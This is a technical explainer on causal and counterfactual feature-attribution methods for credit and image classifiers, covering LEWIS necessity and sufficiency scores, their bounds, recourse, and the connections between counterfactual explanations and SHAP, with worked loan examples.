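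The 28% describes people in the records who resemble Maeve, because LEWIS estimates its probabilities by fitting a regression to the model's predictions. A trained model normally gives the same answer to the same input, so if the purpose of the loan affects none of Maeve's other features, the bank could change that one entry, run the model again and get a yes or no for Maeve herself.

The context determines whom a score describes:

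- **Global scores** have no context and cover everyone. If credit history has a higher necessity score than savings, a worse credit history would reverse more approvals than smaller savings would.
- **Contextual scores** cover a group that the user picks. In the German data, a better checking account is more likely to reverse a refusal for men than for women.
- **Local scores** use all of one person's features as the context.

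For each feature, LEWIS reports the highest score over all pairs of values. This requires ranking the values from worse to better. If they have no natural order, as with the purpose of a loan, LEWIS infers one from the model's outputs.

A local explanation gives each feature a negative and a positive contribution. For a refused person, the negative contribution is the highest sufficiency score among changes to a better value of that feature. For the positive contribution, LEWIS takes refused people with the same context and a worse value, and estimates how often they would have been approved with this person's value. Maeve's credit history is poor but not the worst possible, so it has both contributions.

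### Features the model never reads

In a causal diagram, changing a feature also changes whatever it affects. Suppose a bank's model reads only savings and approves exactly the applicants with large savings. Among high-income applicants, 80% have large savings, compared with 30% of low-income applicants. Suppose also that income causes this difference and that earning more never makes anyone save less. If every low-income applicant had a high income, approvals among them would rise from 30% to 80%. Income therefore has a combined score of 0.5, although the model never reads it. SHAP gives income exactly 0 if it draws replacement values independently, because changing income while keeping savings fixed never changes the output.

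Galhotra and colleagues consider this a major advantage over existing methods. They cite a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of an online pricing program that adjusted prices according to how close a customer lived to competitors' stores. The program did not use income, but its prices disadvantaged people who lived farther from those stores, and these people tended to have lower incomes. Auditors face the same problem with race and gender, which a lender may leave out of its model while using features that depend on them. Galhotra and colleagues add that an algorithm meets a standard called counterfactual fairness if the protected feature's necessity and sufficiency scores are both zero.

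The scores are 0 for any feature with no causal path to the decision. If family wealth raised both income and savings, and income itself had no effect on savings, income would score 0 at the savings-only bank however strongly the two were correlated. Converse necessity would be high whether or not income affected savings. A developer who wants to know which inputs the model uses should still avoid these scores, because if income did affect savings, an income score of 0.5 would wrongly suggest that the model uses income.

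Necessity and sufficiency scores can also assign importance to a feature that played no part in a particular decision. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks the credit scores of men and rejects all women. It refuses a loan to Alice, who has bad credit, without looking at her credit score. Suppose half of the applicants are men and half of each sex have good credit. Changing bad credit to good would get half of the refused applicants with bad credit approved (the men). Changing sex to male would get half of the refused women approved (those with good credit). Both changes therefore have a sufficiency score of 0.5. For Alice, both have a score of 0, because neither change alone would get her the loan.

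Urbaniak and colleagues think that Alice's gender was clearly the cause. They reach this answer by keeping fixed some of what really happened, an idea from Halpern's theory of actual causes that LEWIS does not use. Alice never failed a credit check, so they consider a man who had not failed one either, and the bank would have given him the loan.

### From records to a range

Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a long credit history, so records alone rarely determine these scores. They do limit them. Take a feature with two values, and write do(x′) for setting it to the worse value for everyone. The people whom the bank would then refuse fall into three groups:

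$$P(o'\mid \text{do}(x'))=P(o',x')+P(o'_{x'},x,o)+P(o'_{x'},x,o')$$

The first term covers people who already have the worse value and a refusal. The middle term covers people who have the better value and an approval, and who would lose the loan. Dividing it by P(o,x) gives the necessity score. The last term covers people whom the bank refused despite the better value and would also refuse with the worse one. Records don't show how many of these there are, but the number lies between zero and everyone refused with the better value. Substituting these two extremes gives

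$$\frac{P(o)-P(o\mid \text{do}(x'))}{P(o,x)}\;\le\;NEC\;\le\;\frac{P(o'\mid \text{do}(x'))-P(o',x')}{P(o,x)}$$

with 0 and 1 as outer limits. The range for sufficiency follows by exchanging approval with refusal and the better value with the worse:

$$\frac{P(o\mid \text{do}(x))-P(o)}{P(o',x')}\;\le\;SUF\;\le\;\frac{P(o\mid \text{do}(x))-P(o,x)}{P(o',x')}$$

The combined score is at least P(o | do(x)) − P(o | do(x′)) and at most the smaller of P(o | do(x)) and P(o′ | do(x′)). Tian and Pearl had proved the limits for necessity and sufficiency for yes-or-no features. Galhotra and colleagues extend them to features with more values and to any context that the feature does not affect. Their limits for the combined score omit some terms that Tian and Pearl include, so the limits can be wider than necessary.

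Suppose a bank has records of 100 applicants. Fifty have a long credit history, and the bank approved 40 of them. The other 50 have a short one, and the bank approved 20. Assume there is no confounding, which means that the approval rates differ only because of credit history, so each group would have had the other's rate if it had the other's history. The bank would then have refused 60% of the long-history group, or 30 people, if their histories had been short. It refused 10 people in that group even with their long histories. If those 10 are among the 30, then 20 of the 40 approved people needed their long history, and the necessity score is 0.5. If none of the 10 are, all 30 come from the approved people, and the score is 0.75.

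LEWIS usually settles the matter by assuming monotonicity, which means that a better value never turns an approval into a refusal. Anyone refused with a long history would then also be refused with a short one, so the 10 are among the 30. Monotonicity therefore always selects the lower end of the range. Without confounding, the scores become

$$NEC=\frac{P(o|x)-P(o|x')}{P(o|x)},\qquad SUF=\frac{P(o|x)-P(o|x')}{P(o'|x')},\qquad NESUF=P(o|x)-P(o|x')$$

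| Score for a long credit history | With monotonicity | Without monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| Sufficiency | 0.67 | 0.67 to 1 |
| Combined | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

The combined score exceeds 0.4 by the share of applicants who would get the loan only if their credit history were short. The upper ends of the ranges, such as 0.6 for the combined score, would require 20% of all applicants to be like this, which would be odd. If the bank could show that they make up at most 5%, the combined score would be at most 0.45 and the necessity score at most 0.56. A bank can check this by running its own model, provided that credit history affects none of the model's other inputs.

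Records alone offer only a weak test of monotonicity. Tian and Pearl show that, under monotonicity, the overall approval rate lies between the rate if everyone had a short history and the rate if everyone had a long one. Without confounding, the overall rate is an average of those two, so the test passes whenever the approval rate is higher with long histories. It would pass here even if a long history hurt 20% of applicants.

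Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible if an exposure more than doubled the risk of harm. Without confounding, the necessity score is at least one minus the inverse of the ratio between the rates of harm with and without the exposure. If that ratio is above 2, the harm would probably not have occurred without the exposure. The approval rates of 80% and 40% have a ratio of exactly 2, so the necessity score is at least 0.5.

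### What the diagram changes

Now suppose that the records also show each applicant's age:

| | Long history | Approved | Short history | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 older applicants | 40 | 34 | 10 | 6 |
| 50 younger applicants | 10 | 6 | 40 | 14 |
| All 100 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 20 |

The totals are the same as before, but there is now confounding. Older applicants are more likely to have a long history, and the bank also approves them more often among people with the same history. Part of the gap between 80% and 40% is therefore due to age. If the diagram shows that age affects both credit history and the decision, LEWIS compares people within each age group and then averages over the groups, c:

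$$P(o\mid \text{do}(x))=\sum_{c}P(o\mid x,c)\,P(c)$$

This gives an approval rate of 72.5% if everyone had a long history and 47.5% if everyone had a short one. Assuming monotonicity, the combined score falls from 0.4 to 0.25, the sufficiency score from 0.67 to 0.42, and the necessity score from 0.5 to 0.31, so a court that relied on the doubled rate would have been wrong.

Adjusting for age is right only because a credit history can't change anyone's age. Suppose the same table instead split applicants by their credit card limit, which a long history helps to raise. Adjusting for the limit would remove part of the history's effect, and with no other confounding, the unadjusted 0.5 would be correct. The numbers would be identical in both cases, so we need the diagram to determine whether the necessity score is 0.31 or 0.5.

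Without a causal diagram, LEWIS assumes monotonicity and no confounding. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that its scores then measure the correlation between a feature and the decisions about similar people. They argue that LIME and SHAP also rest on causal assumptions, such as independent features, that are not always stated. This is a fair criticism of those methods, but it doesn't make scores computed without a diagram more reliable.

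Grouping people by a feature such as age also narrows the range without assuming monotonicity. Without groups, the combined score for this table lies between 0.25 and 0.525. Computing the range within each age group and averaging lowers the upper limit to 0.50. Earlier versions of this technique required yes-or-no causes and outcomes, and complete figures for every combination of the grouping features. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* relaxes both requirements. An analyst could use one table that splits applicants by age and another that splits them by employment, without a table that splits them by both. The method uses linear programming to look for the highest and lowest scores compatible with all the tables. It can also use features that lie between the cause and the outcome, such as the card limit, but the constraints then contain products of unknown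 quantities, so the program is no longer linear.

### Advice at the lowest cost

Recourse is a set of actions that would change an unfavourable decision. In LEWIS the user lists the features that the person can act on, chooses a cost for each change and sets a threshold α. The system then looks for the cheapest new values â whose sufficiency score reaches the threshold:

$$\min_{\hat a}\ \text{Cost}(a,\hat a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad SUF_{\hat a}(v)\ge\alpha$$

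Here a stands for the current values of those features and v for the values of all the person's features. An ordinary counterfactual search changes some inputs and holds the others fixed, while LEWIS lets an action affect other features. For example, raising an applicant's income can also raise her savings without a separate action.

To solve this from records, Galhotra and colleagues replace the sufficiency score with its lower limit. Let k be the features that the actions don't affect, and assume that people who share k differ in no other way that matters. The condition then becomes

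$$P(o\mid \hat a,k)\;\ge\;P(o\mid a,k)+\alpha\,P(o'\mid a,k)$$

In the version of the example without confounding, the bank approves 40% of applicants with a short credit history. With α at 0.9, LEWIS would accept only a change that raised the approval rate to at least 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 94%, because the 40% whom the bank would approve anyway don't count towards the score. A long credit history would raise the rate only to 80%, so the applicant would need to change something else as well. With α at 0.6, the required rate is 76%, so a long history would be enough. The advice doesn't depend on monotonicity, because the condition uses the lower limit.

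A logistic regression makes the condition linear, so the search becomes an integer program that picks at most one new value for each feature. *Demonstration of Generating Explanations for Black-Box Algorithms Using Lewis* (Wang, Galhotra and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to a refused applicant from the German data. The method recommended raising the checking account balance above 200 Deutschmarks and shortening the loan to under 10 months. Shortening the loan would raise the monthly payments unless the applicant borrowed less, so whether the recommendation is sensible depends on the costs that the user entered.

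### Tests against LIME and SHAP

Galhotra and colleagues tested LEWIS on the German credit data, a census dataset for predicting income, a dataset about drug use, and records from COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending. They also used a synthetic version of the credit data, with 10,000 cases generated from known equations. The model was a random forest unless they stated otherwise. LEWIS took less than eight seconds to produce any global, local or recourse result.

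In the German data, credit history and the state of the checking account had sufficiency scores near 1 but low necessity scores. Improving either one reverses most refusals, but an approved applicant usually has several things in their favour and can lose one and still be approved. The COMPAS analysis used the program's own risk scores. An increase in prior crimes was more likely to turn a favourable score into an unfavourable one for Black defendants than for white defendants.

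The comparison with LIME and SHAP used rankings, because the scores are on different scales:

| Data | Ranking by LEWIS | Ranking by other methods | Reason given for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, all cases | Occupation, education and marital status at the top | SHAP ranks age higher | Older people are more often married and have better jobs |
| COMPAS, all cases | Juvenile crime above age | SHAP ranks age above juvenile crime | COMPAS uses signs of juvenile delinquency |
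| German credit, one refusal | Age among the strongest negative features | LIME and SHAP miss the effects of age on other features | Savings, housing and credit history improve with age |
| Synthetic credit, all cases | Age and sex clearly above zero | SHAP gives both almost zero | Both act only through savings and account status |

The evidence from the real datasets is weak, since nobody knows the right ranking and the researchers judged the results by intuition and earlier studies. They also reason inconsistently about age. They fault SHAP for ranking age highly in the census data because age is correlated with marriage and occupation, yet for one person in the same data, they credit LEWIS with giving age a high score because it affects marriage and occupation.

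The synthetic data provide a better test because the true scores can be calculated from the equations. LEWIS's estimates were consistently close to the true scores, and their spread shrank as the sample grew. SHAP's near-zero scores for age and sex are correct for the different quantity that SHAP measures, since the model's output did not depend directly on either feature.

The researchers also made the effect of age in the synthetic data non-monotonic. They measured the violation of monotonicity as the share of approved people with the worse value who would have been refused with the better one. As long as this share stayed below 0.25, the scores were within 5% of the truth and the ranking did not change. This result comes from one dataset, and the error can be larger, as in the credit history example. If a long history would lead to refusal for a quarter of the approved people with short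 histories, LEWIS gives a combined score of 0.4 when the true score is 0.5, and a sufficiency score of 0.67 when the true score is 0.83.

The recourse test used 1,000 refused cases from the synthetic data, with α set to 0.9 and the same cost for every one-step change. In every case, LEWIS's advice had a true sufficiency above 0.9 at the lowest possible cost. With a diagram of 100 features, the running time grew from 1.65 seconds when five features were actionable to 8.35 seconds when all 100 were. On Maeve's case, LEWIS and LinearIP, a recourse tool for linear models, gave the same advice at low thresholds, but LinearIP found no solution at thresholds above 0.8.

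Anadiotis, in *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2021 Paper*, reran the experiments with the original code and data on a different machine. Most results fully matched the published ones, and the few numbers that differed didn't affect the conclusions. Discontinued packages caused some trouble with the Python environment. Because the rerun used the same causal diagrams, it can't show whether those diagrams are right.

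### How binning changes a score

LEWIS assumes that every feature has a limited number of values, so users have to sort continuous features such as income into bins. The choice of bins can change a score a lot. Suppose that the bank approved 20 of the 50 applicants with a short credit history: 5 of the 25 with less than five years and 15 of the 25 with five to ten years. With two bins, short and long, a long history has a sufficiency score of 0.67 for all refused applicants with a short one. If the short bin is split at five years, the score is 0.75 for refused applicants with less than five years and 0.5 for those with five to ten.

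The global scores also rise, because LEWIS takes the highest score over all pairs of values. The combined score rises from 0.4 with two bins to 0.6 with three, because the largest gap is now between 20% and 80%. A feature with many bins therefore has more chances of a high score than a yes-or-no feature, and some of its bins may contain very few people. A ranking of features by these scores could partly reflect how many bins each one has.

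### Learning the diagram from data

Galhotra and colleagues took their diagrams for the credit, census and COMPAS data from earlier research. A bank usually has no such source. Takahashi, Shimizu and Tanaka (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery*, therefore learn the diagram from the data with causal discovery algorithms, which infer the directions of arrows from statistical patterns. They generated data from a known diagram with eight variables, learned a diagram with several algorithms, and compared the resulting combined scores with the true ones. The table gives the average error for some of these algorithms, on a scale from 0 to 1:

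| Relations between features | Random variation | Algorithm | Error with the learned diagram | Error with no diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Uniform | DirectLiNGAM | 0.003 | 0.171 |
| Linear | Bell-shaped | DirectLiNGAM | 0.361 | 0.191 |
| Linear | Bell-shaped | PC, with a hint | 0.009 to 0.101 | 0.191 |
| Nonlinear | Uniform | PC, with a hint | 0.018 | 0.034 |
| Nonlinear | Bell-shaped | RESIT | 0.029 | 0.037 |

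The hint is that the prediction causes none of the features, which is always true of a model's output. PC sometimes can't determine which way an arrow points, so its error is a range from the best to the worst way of completing the diagram.

DirectLiNGAM assumes that the random variation is not bell-shaped. It recovered the scores almost perfectly when that assumption held, but otherwise using its learned diagram was almost twice as bad as using no diagram. An analyst with real data may not know which case applies, and Takahashi and colleagues recommend considering several algorithms. In the nonlinear data with bell-shaped variation, the errors were small, but even the best method ranked the features poorly (its rank correlation with the true order was 0.39). Takahashi and colleagues suspect that monotonicity fails in these data.

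They applied the method to 14,018 business customers of Shiga Bank in Japan. A random forest classified each company's credit rating as high or low from its industry, capital, number of employees, annual sales and balance-sheet total. They assumed that industry affects the other four features and used DirectLiNGAM to find the remaining arrows. In the resulting diagram, capital affects both sales and the balance-sheet total, as bankers would expect. Industry had the highest combined score, followed by capital. Without the diagram, all the scores were lower, especially capital's.

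Takahashi and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is useful when nobody knows the causal diagram. The evidence is limited because there are no true scores to compare with. Industry also ranks first partly because it is assumed to affect everything else, and a company with a low rating can hardly change its industry.

### What a score for one person means

The formulas for the ranges and the exact values hold only if the context excludes every feature affected by the one being scored. Yet Galhotra and colleagues define a local score as one whose context is all of the person's other features. At the savings-only bank, take a refused applicant with a low income and small savings. If the context includes her savings, the formula compares high-income and low-income people who all have small savings. The model refuses them all, so income scores 0. If the context leaves out savings,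 the formula gives (0.8 − 0.3)/0.7, or 0.71. The recourse program leaves out affected features such as savings, so LEWIS could advise her to earn more while showing that her income made no difference.

The higher figure is a better answer to her question, but it is an average over refused low-income people who match her on the features that income doesn't affect. For a feature that affects many others, that group can be very large. In the diagram that Wang and colleagues used for the German data, nothing affects age or sex. If age affects everything except sex, the context for a local score for age can contain only sex, and all refused women of the same age would get the same local score.

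A score that uses everything known about one person requires not only a diagram but also the full equations that relate each feature to its causes and to unobserved background factors. Pearl's three-step method is to infer the person's background factors from their actual features, change the feature being scored, and recompute everything it affects. Galhotra and colleagues consider it impractical to require full equations.

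Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, examine what happens when some of this knowledge is missing. They use LEWIS's sentence form to explain image classifiers, with concepts such as "gray hair" in place of pixels. The classifiers label faces in celebrity photographs as young or not, or as attractive or not. The researchers use a causal model to calculate how a change in one concept would affect the others, and then an image generator to alter the photograph to match.

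For one photograph of a woman whom the classifier judged young, they computed the chance that it would have judged her old if she had been old. When the generator made her look older without adding anything else, the classifier still judged her young. When it also added gray hair or glasses, the classifier judged her old. The answer therefore depends on how likely she would have been to have either of these. They computed it in three ways:

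| What the analyst assumes | One photograph: older age | Group of women: makeup |
|---|---|---|
| Full equations | 0.121 | 0.410 |
| The diagram and the data only | 0.121 to 0.138 | 0.401 to 0.442 |
| Concepts don't affect one another | 0 | 0.353 |

The last column gives the chance that makeup would have changed the label for young women without makeup whom the other classifier labeled unattractive. In the diagram, makeup also affects whether a nose looks pointy and whether eyebrows look arched. Ignoring these effects gives an estimate below the interval.

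The intervals cover every set of equations compatible with the diagram and the data, so they don't require monotonicity. They are narrow here, so an analyst who didn't trust the full equations could report them instead with little loss of precision. They don't account for mistakes in the diagram or the image generator. Bjøru and colleagues learned most of the diagram from data and used a large language model to choose the directions of the arrows. They admit that one arrow, from gender to smiling, may not represent a real causal process.

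Urbaniak and colleagues instead use a method for cases like Alice's that requires a complete probabilistic causal model, fitted in advance, and summarises its results as a single average score. They acknowledge that many mechanisms can fit the same data equally well. The score therefore depends partly on which mechanisms the analyst considered plausible, and an applicant who receives only the score cannot know how different it might have been.

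## Turning counterfactuals into attribution scores, and when the two match

Anyone who can run a model can check an attribution against counterfactuals by resetting some of the applicant's features and seeing whether the decision changes. This requires no past records or causal diagram. In an additive model, where each feature adds its own points whatever the other features are, the test is unnecessary because the attributions are enough to work out whether the decision would change.

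### When attributions predict every flip

Suppose a bank refuses everyone whose risk score is above 0.50, and an applicant scores 0.70. Compared with a baseline applicant who scores 0.36, her heavy debts add 0.15, a missed payment adds 0.12, a short time in her job adds 0.06 and a recent change of address adds 0.01. These four numbers are also her SHAP scores if the baseline applicant is the reference. Write the model f as a constant plus one function per feature, with x for the applicant, b for the baseline and R for a set of features to reset. Then

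$$\phi_i=f_i(x_i)-f_i(b_i),\qquad f(x\text{ with }R\text{ reset})=f(x)-\sum_{i\in R}\phi_i$$

The first equation holds because feature i adds the same amount in every order, so its average over the orders is that amount. The second follows from resetting the features one after another. Resetting a set of features therefore flips the decision exactly when their attributions add up to at least the margin, 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20.

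| Features reset to the baseline | Sum of attributions | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 0.15 | 0.55 | Refuse |
| Debts, missed payment | 0.27 | 0.43 | Approve |
| Debts, short job | 0.21 | 0.49 | Approve |
| Debts, address | 0.16 | 0.54 | Refuse |
| Missed payment, short job, address | 0.19 | 0.51 | Refuse |

The minimal flip sets are the debts together with either the missed payment or the short job. The debts are not a but-for cause, because the bank still refuses her if the debts alone return to the baseline. They are sufficient, because the bank also refuses her if everything else returns to the baseline. A set is sufficient when the attributions of all the other features add up to less than the margin. The missed payment and the short job are also sufficient as a pair, since the other two attributions total 0.16. The change of address has a positive score but belongs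 to no minimal flip set or minimal sufficient set.

"Flip" and "sufficient" refer here only to resets to the baseline. If she could cut her debts well below the baseline applicant's, that change alone might get her the loan. For a logistic regression, the attributions and the threshold must both be in log-odds, because the model is additive in the log-odds but not in the probability. If the reference is a dataset instead of one baseline, resetting a feature lowers the score by its attribution only on average.

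The rule breaks down when features interact, as they do at the original bank, which refuses people with low income and either a missed payment or small savings without a guarantor. We can compute SHAP scores by starting from an ideal applicant with none of the four adverse facts and adding the real applicant's facts one at a time, in each of the 24 possible orders. Low income turns the approval into a refusal in 14 orders, the missed payment in 6, and the small savings and the missing guarantor in 2 each, so their scores are 7/12, 3/12, 1/12 and 1/12. If a refusal counts as 1 and the threshold is one half, the margin is also one half. The scores for the missed payment and the small savings add up to only 4/12, which is less than the margin, yet changing both facts gets her the loan.

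### Counting how often counterfactuals change a feature

If attributions don't predict flips in general, one can still work in the other direction and calculate attributions from flips. Mothilal and colleagues suggest generating several counterfactuals for a case and scoring each feature by the share of them that change it. Their reasoning is that a feature that changes more often must matter more to the outcome. With X′ for the set of counterfactuals, the frequency score is

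$$\Psi_i=\frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{x'\in X'}\mathbb{1}[x'_i\neq x_i]$$

where the symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. They generate between one and eight counterfactuals, either with DiCE or by restarting Wachter's search from random points, and average the shares over the different set sizes.

For the refused applicant, the three minimal flips are a higher income, a clean record with larger savings, and a clean record with a guarantor. The missed payment changes in two of the three, so it scores 2/3. Income, savings and guarantor score 1/3 each. The missed payment scores highest even though a clean record alone would not get her the loan, while a higher income alone would.

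The scores also depend on which counterfactuals the tool returns. If it returns only the nearest one, income scores 1 and everything else 0. If it returns two, one with a higher income and the other with a clean record and larger savings, savings scores 1/2 and the guarantor 0, although the rule treats them alike.

### Using counterfactuals as the reference for SHAP

The other way to join the two kinds of explanation starts with SHAP. Albini, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, keep its formula but use a set of counterfactuals for the person as the reference:

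$$v(S)=\frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{x'\in X'} f\bigl(x_S,\;x'_{F\setminus S}\bigr)$$

The features in S keep the person's values, and the rest take the values of a counterfactual x′. The scores are the Shapley values of this v, and Albini and colleagues call them CF-SHAP.

They make this change because the usual references include people unlike the applicant. The whole training set mixes approvals and refusals, and many of the people the bank approved may be nothing like her. Albini and colleagues think a refused person wants to know why the bank turned her down when it accepted similar people. Their example is a model with two features, A and B. Measured against the training set, A has a negative score because the applicant's value is better than the typical one, which suggests that A protects her from refusal. Measured against nearby approved people, both features count towards the refusal, A more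 than B.

She also can't tell from a score whether to raise or lower a feature. Two refused applicants can have the same high score for A even though one needs a lower value of A and the other a higher one. Albini and colleagues therefore report each score with a trend, which is +1 if the feature's average value among the counterfactuals is above the person's own and −1 if it is below.

The experiments used two loan datasets, HELOC (home equity lines of credit) and Lending Club, and a wine-quality dataset. The counterfactuals were the 100 most similar training cases for which the model had made the opposite decision. For up to 4,000 adverse decisions per dataset, the experiments simulated a person who changes only the features with the highest scores, in the direction of the trend, until the decision flips. They measured the size of the change by how far each feature moved through the ranks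 of the training data. On all three datasets, CF-SHAP flipped decisions with smaller changes more often than SHAP did with any of three standard references, and its advantage tended to grow with the number of features the simulated person could change.

The comparison changes the trends as well as the scores. CF-SHAP came with a trend for each person, while the standard versions had to use one overall trend per feature, taken from its correlation with the outcome. Some of CF-SHAP's advantage may therefore come from better trends rather than better scores. The people were also simulated, and Albini and colleagues don't claim to predict how real users would act on an explanation.

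Another drawback is that the reference now depends on the model. With a fixed reference, the SHAP scores for the average of two models are the averages of their scores. With CF-SHAP this can fail, because each model has its own counterfactuals.

### Three changes that make the scores equal

Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that frequency scores and CF-SHAP become identical after three changes:

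1. **SHAP explains the yes-or-no decision instead of the model's numerical output.** In the scorecard example, the scores of 0.15, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.01 then become 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 0. The missed payment and the short job are now equal, because each matters only in combination with the other.
2. **Every counterfactual shares out one unit of credit.** If it changes c features, each of them gets 1/c instead of 1. Like the SHAP scores for a yes-or-no decision, these normalised frequencies add up to 1.
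3. **Every counterfactual is maximally sparse.** Restoring any of the changed features, alone or with others, brings back the original decision.

Both scores are averages over the counterfactuals, so we only need to prove the result for one counterfactual at a time. Let C be the set of c features that this counterfactual changes.

- A feature outside C has the same value in the applicant and the counterfactual. Adding it never changes the decision, so its Shapley value is 0, and so is its frequency.
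- The Shapley values add up to the difference between the two decisions. With 1 for the original decision and 0 for the other, that is 1.
- Start from the counterfactual and add the applicant's own values in some order. By maximal sparsity, the original decision returns with the first feature from C, and adding more of them doesn't undo it. That first feature gets the whole credit for the order.
- Each feature in C comes first in the same share of orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/c, which is its normalised frequency.

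The loan example shows the equality and how it fails. The three counterfactuals that correspond to the minimal flips are all maximally sparse, but the ideal applicant, a single counterfactual that reverses all four facts, is not.

| Counterfactuals | Score | Low income | Missed payment | Small savings | No guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three minimal flips | Frequency | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
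| Three minimal flips | Normalised frequency | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Three minimal flips | SHAP | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| All four reversed | Frequency | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four reversed | Normalised frequency | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| All four reversed | SHAP | 7/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

Because the counterfactual reverses all four facts, they have equal frequencies and can't be ranked. SHAP can rank them because it also tests combinations in which only some of the facts are reversed. If the counterfactual had also changed the last digit of her phone number, which the model ignores, that digit would have a normalised frequency of 1/5 but a SHAP score of 0. Albini and colleagues see this as the main weakness of frequency scores.

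Maximal sparsity is sufficient for the two scores to be equal, but not necessary. For the bank that refuses only people with both a missed payment and heavy debts, a counterfactual that clears both isn't maximally sparse, because the applicant would still be approved with either problem restored. Both methods still give each fact 1/2, because the rule treats the two alike. The 2023 paper also gives a weaker condition that holds exactly when the two scores agree for one counterfactual, but notes that in practice this amounts to requiring equal SHAP scores for all the changed features.

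When features have more than two values, a maximally sparse counterfactual can still change more features than needed to flip the decision. Suppose an applicant could get the loan with a high income, or with a middle income and larger savings. The counterfactual with a middle income and larger savings is maximally sparse, because undoing either change brings back the refusal, yet a high income alone would have flipped the decision. Both methods give savings a score of 1/2 from this counterfactual.

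Albini and colleagues extend the theorem to other ways of dividing credit that give c equally placed features 1/c each. They list the Banzhaf value as one of these. It is the share of combinations of the other features in which a given feature decides the outcome. For a maximally sparse counterfactual with three changed features, this share is 1/4, since a feature is decisive only if neither of the other two has been restored. The Banzhaf value therefore matches the normalised frequency only after the features' values are rescaled to add up to 1.

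### An example that doesn't fit its definition

The toy example in the 2023 paper uses the same rule as the original bank, with features 1 to 4 corresponding to low income, the missed payment, small savings and the missing guarantor. Its SHAP scores of 7/12, 3/12, 1/12 and 1/12 are correct. The paper also lists {1,2} and {1,3,4} as maximally sparse sets of changes, but this appears to be wrong.

There are fifteen ways to change at least one of the four facts, and eleven of them flip the decision. Eight of these include the change to income, and the other three combine a clean payment record with larger savings, a guarantor or both. Only {1}, {2,3} and {2,4} are minimal, meaning that they contain no smaller set of changes that also flips the decision. The listed sets {1,2} and {1,3,4} are not minimal because the change to income alone leads to approval.

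The listed sets are the applicant's minimal sufficient sets. Keeping the facts in either set guarantees a refusal, but the definition concerns changing them. If these sets met the definition, the theorem would be false. For a counterfactual that changes only income and the payment record, SHAP gives income all the credit, because the applicant still has small savings and no guarantor, while the normalised frequency gives income and the payment record 1/2 each.

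The description of the example contains the same reversal. According to the paper, restoring feature 1 to its original value makes the counterfactual invalid, but an ideal applicant with a low income still gets the loan. Changing feature 1 alone is, however, enough to overturn the original refusal.

It also affects one line of the published proof, which states that the original decision disappears if all but one of the changed features keep the applicant's values. But by the definition of maximal sparsity, keeping even one of those values preserves the decision. The line is correct if the game instead measures the effect of changing a set of features, and the theorem still holds because both games have the same Shapley values.

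### How much each change matters on real data

In 2023, Albini and colleagues measured how much each of the three changes affects the ranking of features. They trained gradient-boosted trees on HELOC (23 features), Lending Club (20) and Adult (12), which is census data for predicting income. As in the earlier tests, 100 similar people with the opposite decision served as the counterfactuals. A search then undid unneeded feature changes in each counterfactual until few remained, and kept the result with the smallest total change. For 1,000 cases, the researchers compared the rankings before and after each of the three changes using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

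| Change | Rank correlation between before and after |
|---|---|
| Normalise the frequency scores | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Use the yes-or-no decision in SHAP, ordinary counterfactuals | 0.89 |
| Use the yes-or-no decision in SHAP, sparse counterfactuals | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| Make the counterfactuals sparse, SHAP scores | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| Make the counterfactuals sparse, frequency scores | 0.03 to 0.77 |

Sparsity matters far more than the other two changes, especially for the frequency scores. In the worst case, ordinary and sparse counterfactuals gave almost unrelated frequency rankings. This fits the loan example, where SHAP, unlike the frequency score, could already ignore a phone digit.

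Normalising barely changed the rankings, although in the loan example it brings the missed payment down from first place to a tie with income. A likely reason is that two real people differ in most of their features, so nearly all the counterfactuals change about the same number of features and dividing by that number has little effect. This would also explain why the raw frequencies are so uninformative. Two people almost never have exactly the same balance, so the balance would score close to 1 whether or not the model used it.

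The search for sparse counterfactuals uses a slightly looser condition than the definition. It stops when undoing any single change brings back the original decision, without checking whether undoing two at once would also bring it back. The two conditions are equivalent if restoring more of a person's original values never moves them away from the original decision. Tree models don't guarantee this, and without it the equality can fail.

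Sparse counterfactuals can also be less plausible. The 100 neighbours are real people, while someone who matches the applicant in all but two features may not exist. Albini and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite it as the probable reason why the versions of SHAP they tested differed most in plausibility on Lending Club. They defend sparsity for users who want to know how the model works rather than how features go together in the population.

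### Attributions from altered images

Counting changed features is no use for images. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains about 200,000 numbers, and changes too small to see can flip a classifier's decision. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, therefore score attributes that people can name, such as glasses or lipstick. Their method has three steps:

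1. Encode the image as a short list of numbers from which an image generator can rebuild it.
2. Adjust those numbers, a small step at a time, in the direction that moves the classifier's output most, until it reaches a chosen target. The generator then produces the counterfactual image.
3. Run a separate predictor for each attribute on the original and on the counterfactual, and use the difference as the attribute's score.

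With g_a for the predictor of attribute a, the score is

$$\phi_a(x,x')=\frac{g_a(x')-g_a(x)}{\text{range of }a}$$

The range is 1 for a yes-or-no attribute. Averaging these scores over many images, with the sign reversed for images the classifier placed in the positive class, summarizes the overall behavior of the classifier.

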